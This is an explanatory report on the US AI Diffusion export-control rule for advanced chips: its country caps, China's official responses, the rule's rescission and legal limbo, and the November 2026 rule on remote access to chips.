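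CSIS judged that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei was at least one to two generations behind and could not replace Nvidia in the short term, which suggests that buyers had no other supplier to turn to. It also cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 75% of AI data center capacity was already in Tier 1, so the caps would have had little immediate effect on most Tier 2 countries. Even so, CSIS argues that telling a country it isn't allowed to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

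The caps fixed an amount of computing power through 2027, while the leading developers' clusters kept growing. CSIS calculates that a cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, which provide the same total computing power. That total would have been a shrinking share of what the leading developers used. Huawei's lag limited buyers' alternatives mainly in the short term, so the caps were more likely to push buyers toward those alternatives by 2027 than in 2025. Since BIS never enforced the caps, there is no evidence of how buyers would have reacted.

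Supporters could also point out that a Tier 2 company that wanted more chips than the caps allowed could seek validated status instead of turning to China. Rhodium Group notes that restricting chips everywhere and then granting exemptions gave BIS leverage to make data center companies track and report their chips. The Carnegie Endowment likewise saw an effort to get businesses around the world to adopt US standards. However, CSIS points out that many Tier 2 firms had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and that removing it to qualify would have been difficult and expensive.

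### How a country could move

A Tier 2 government could improve its country's position only by giving the assurances that could double its cap. BIS did not publish a model agreement or say how strict the commitments had to be. Paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5, the list of countries that had given assurances, was still empty in September 2025, according to BIS's *Part 740*. By then BIS had said it would not apply the rule, so governments had little reason to negotiate.

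Joining paragraph (b) would not have put a country in Tier 1. If Poland had given assurances and received the full increase, its cap would have doubled, while Germany had no cap. Polish companies still could not have used the Tier 1 exception or obtained universal validated status.

A country could enter Tier 1 only if BIS amended the regulation to add it to paragraph (a). BIS set out no application process and no timetable for reconsidering the list. It promised to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but that review covered the size of the caps for later years, not which countries were subject to them.

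## China's response and the end of the tiers

China's government condemned the AI Diffusion rule on the day BIS released it. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to US relations with Tier 2 countries. It took another 18 months to remove the tiers from the regulations.

### The Commerce Ministry's complaints

On 13 January 2025, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) objected that the rule extended US "extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, *Ministry: China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The spokesperson was right, since BIS had extended the foreign direct product rule to chips bound for any country. The complaint was weaker for China's own purchases, which US law already covered.

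The spokesperson also said the rule obstructed third parties engaged in "normal trade" with China. Most trade between China and Tier 2 countries did not involve advanced chips, and the rule did not restrict it. The US government argued that much of the chip trade was not normal. When BIS announced the rule, it presented it as a way to counter circumvention by countries of concern, and it had reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

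Preventing diversion can't be the whole reason validated end users had to stop relying on Chinese suppliers for certain equipment, because buying a network switch from China does not send any American chips there. Security is a more likely reason, since a supplier with hidden access to a data center's network might be able to steal model weights.

The condition was voluntary in that companies did not have to seek validated status, but without that status a large operator in Tier 2 had to compete for a share of the national cap. So the ministry was right that the rule interfered with other countries' trade with China, at least for companies that wanted a lot of chips.

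The spokesperson also called the rule a "blatant violation" of multilateral trade rules but did not name one. The most likely one is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, which generally forbids quantity limits on exports, and the national caps look like such limits. But the treaty has an exception for essential security interests, and the United States has long argued that each government may judge for itself what those interests require. Because of this exception, the ministry's claim was arguable, but "blatant" overstated it.

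### What US companies said

The ministry also complained that the Biden administration had ignored American industry. The spokesperson said that US technology companies and trade groups considered the rule hasty and excessive and had urged the administration to stop it.

The spokesperson named no companies, but two prominent ones had publicly made similar objections. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out computing power from its data centers, wrote on 5 January that the rule would be "one of the most destructive to ever hit the US technology industry". Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it was released. Both statements appear in *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

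Nvidia also said that the rule would control technology already available in ordinary gaming computers. This was misleading, because gaming cards sold to buyers outside Tier 3 did not need a license. Nvidia argued more broadly that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. That may be right, but Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, as did Oracle, whose foreign data centers would have faced the rule's limits.

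The charge of haste is partly fair, since BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments. But Glueck criticized it by name eight days before its release, so at least some companies knew roughly what was coming. Companies also had four months to comment before they had to comply.

The ministry's decision to cite these objections was a little odd, because Glueck mainly feared that the United States would hand most of the global market for AI and GPUs "to our Chinese competitors". If he was right, China was denouncing a rule that would help its own chipmakers.

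The spokesperson said the rule harmed businesses worldwide, including American ones. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Global Times that limits on other countries would shrink chip companies' global market even if allies were exempt. Ma also said that Chinese operators and some computing centers already used domestic chips almost entirely. If so, the direct harm to China would be small, which fits the rule's text, since Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial before and after it. The effect on everyone else is unknown because BIS never enforced the caps.

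### The Foreign Ministry's remarks

The following day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the US had chosen to "split the world into tiers", giving access to countries that were "close" and barring "the rest". He argued that the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025).

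Guo was right about the tiers, and every Tier 1 member was a wealthy economy. But the rule did not bar "the rest". Tier 2 countries could import chips up to a cap, which was far higher than most developing countries were likely to need by 2027. Wealthy countries such as Switzerland and Singapore had the same cap. Guo's description fits Tier 3 better, although the US had refused chips to those countries before it created the tiers.

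Guo's remarks were aimed at least partly at governments in Tier 2, some of which, such as Poland's, had complaints about their placement. He contrasted the US policy with China's own proposals for AI cooperation and promised to help "all countries" benefit from the technology, presenting China as the more generous partner.

### Whether China retaliated

The Commerce Ministry ended its statement by promising "necessary measures" to protect China's interests. China does not appear to have publicly tied any measure to the AI Diffusion rule.

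The Chinese actions that came closest to a response to the AI Diffusion rule began after BIS had decided not to enforce it. In September 2025, MOFCOM opened an "anti-discrimination" investigation into US measures against China's chip industry. MOFCOM cited export controls and tariff investigations of recent years but did not name the rule. It again complained about US export controls in general when it began an anti-dumping case over imports of American analog chips.

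A month later, China tightened its controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic products. In a statement reposted by the web portal 网易 (NetEase), the ministry called this a normal step in improving China's export control system. It also accused Washington of having long abused export controls. The AI Diffusion rule may have added to that grievance, but the ministry did not present the rule as the reason for the new controls.

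### The May 2025 announcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

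The word "downgrading" is accurate for most of Tier 2, including Poland and Malaysia, but less accurate for the United Arab Emirates and other countries that already faced a license requirement.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

The administration did not list China's objections among its reasons for dropping the rule. Morrison Foerster says the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. On the same day, BIS also warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, and of letting American chips train Chinese AI models. The administration was therefore abandoning limits on third countries while keeping up the pressure on China.

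### Eighteen months of legal uncertainty

The press release did not change the Code of Federal Regulations, which still required companies to get a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere. A company that sold 5,000 H100s to one Polish buyer in late 2025 without a license would have broken the rule as written, although BIS had said it would not enforce it.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, in November 2025 whether the announcement counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a period in which to reject them.

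The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun the process of rescinding the tiers, so there was nothing final to review. GAO agreed about the planned rescission but not about the order to stop enforcement (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 12 May 2026). That order applied to every company, took effect at once and suspended obligations that the regulation still imposed. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress, and that the AI Diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

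The decision did not bring back the tiers in practice. Holland & Knight points out that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a regulation. But companies now had an official opinion that the regulation they were ignoring was in force, and Pillsbury writes that they had to judge the risk themselves.

A second problem was that some exporters were unsure whether the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied, because BIS had moved it to another section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion rule. On 31 May 2026, in response to industry questions, BIS issued guidance saying that it did, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

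The guidance settled a question that BIS had created a year earlier. Beijing was paying attention to such efforts. Huang and Xie (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"*, that MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian responded on 4 June to a question about US moves to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip controls.

Meanwhile, the United States had eased its policy toward China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application without presuming approval or denial. Exports of these chips to China still required a license, but approval was more likely than it would have been under Tier 3.

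BIS tried once to finish the rescission before November. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had planned to repeal parts of the AI Diffusion rule and then introduce a "more streamlined framework" for selling American AI abroad.

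### The November 2026 rule

BIS finally removed the tiers on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in the Federal Register (91 FR 74970). Surprisingly for an agency describing its own regulation, BIS said in its press release (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wrote the rule and directed its release.

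The new rule ended the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. BIS restored license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, much as they had been before January 2025. It also added five countries with what it called a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add more after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

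Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion rule: the license exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The extraterritorial reach that MOFCOM had criticized first in January 2025 therefore remained after the tiers ended, though it matters less when fewer destinations require a license.

The table shows what the changes meant for an ordinary local buyer of the stronger chips, with no Chinese parent company or customers.

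| Country | Before January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | No license | License for more than about 1,700 H100s a year, under a national cap of about 50,000 | No license |
| Malaysia | No license | Same as Poland | License required |
| UAE | License, with a presumption of approval | Same cap as Poland; unclear whether small orders needed a license | Apparently no license |
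| China | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of denial | License required; BIS had moved some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026 |

Poland is back to its position before the rule. The UAE is better off than it was then, because BIS had moved it out of Group D by August 2026 and the restored licensing requirement no longer seems to cover it. Malaysia now faces a licensing requirement that it didn't face before the rule, but it no longer faces a cap. Whether this is better than Tier 2 depends on how readily officials approve applications, and Malaysian companies can no longer count on the published allowance that Tier 2 would have given them.

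The five additions fit a policy aimed at diversion much better than Tier 2 did. BIS could now restrict Malaysia without also capping Portugal, and it gave a reason for singling out these countries, which it had never done for individual members of Tier 2.

The new rule is less favorable to allies than the old one in one respect. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the seller meets reporting requirements. A German cloud company in Malaysia therefore lacks an exemption that a US one has. Under the AI Diffusion rule, both could have sought universal validated status.

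BIS has not given up the idea of ranking countries. It warned that governments tolerating evasion could face consequences including "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". In May 2025, it had cited the downgrading of foreign countries as a reason to abandon the tiers.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The rule's title refers to a gap the tiers had left mostly open. A Chinese company could not easily buy advanced chips, but it could rent time on them in a foreign data center. In 2009, BIS took the position that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

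Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with a parent there. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}825} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

This applies in every country, so a data center in Germany or Poland is covered. It also applies if a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after getting the chips. Companies that were providing such services before the rule came out have 90 days to get a license.

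BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could presumably still use a Malaysian data center to recommend TikTok videos, but a data center that rented the company thousands of H100s to train a large general-purpose model would need a license.

### Beijing's second response

MOFCOM replied on 17 November 2026, the day after the rule became public. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson accused the US of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry had made nearly the same accusation in January 2025, but it fits the new rule better because a Malaysian data center may now need US permission based on whom it serves, even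 if its chips stay in the data center.

The Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM went further, threatening "countermeasures", but only if Washington insisted on "going its own way". It also asked for a return to consultation and said the US had departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet within days, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The planned meeting may explain why the ministry left room for a deal.
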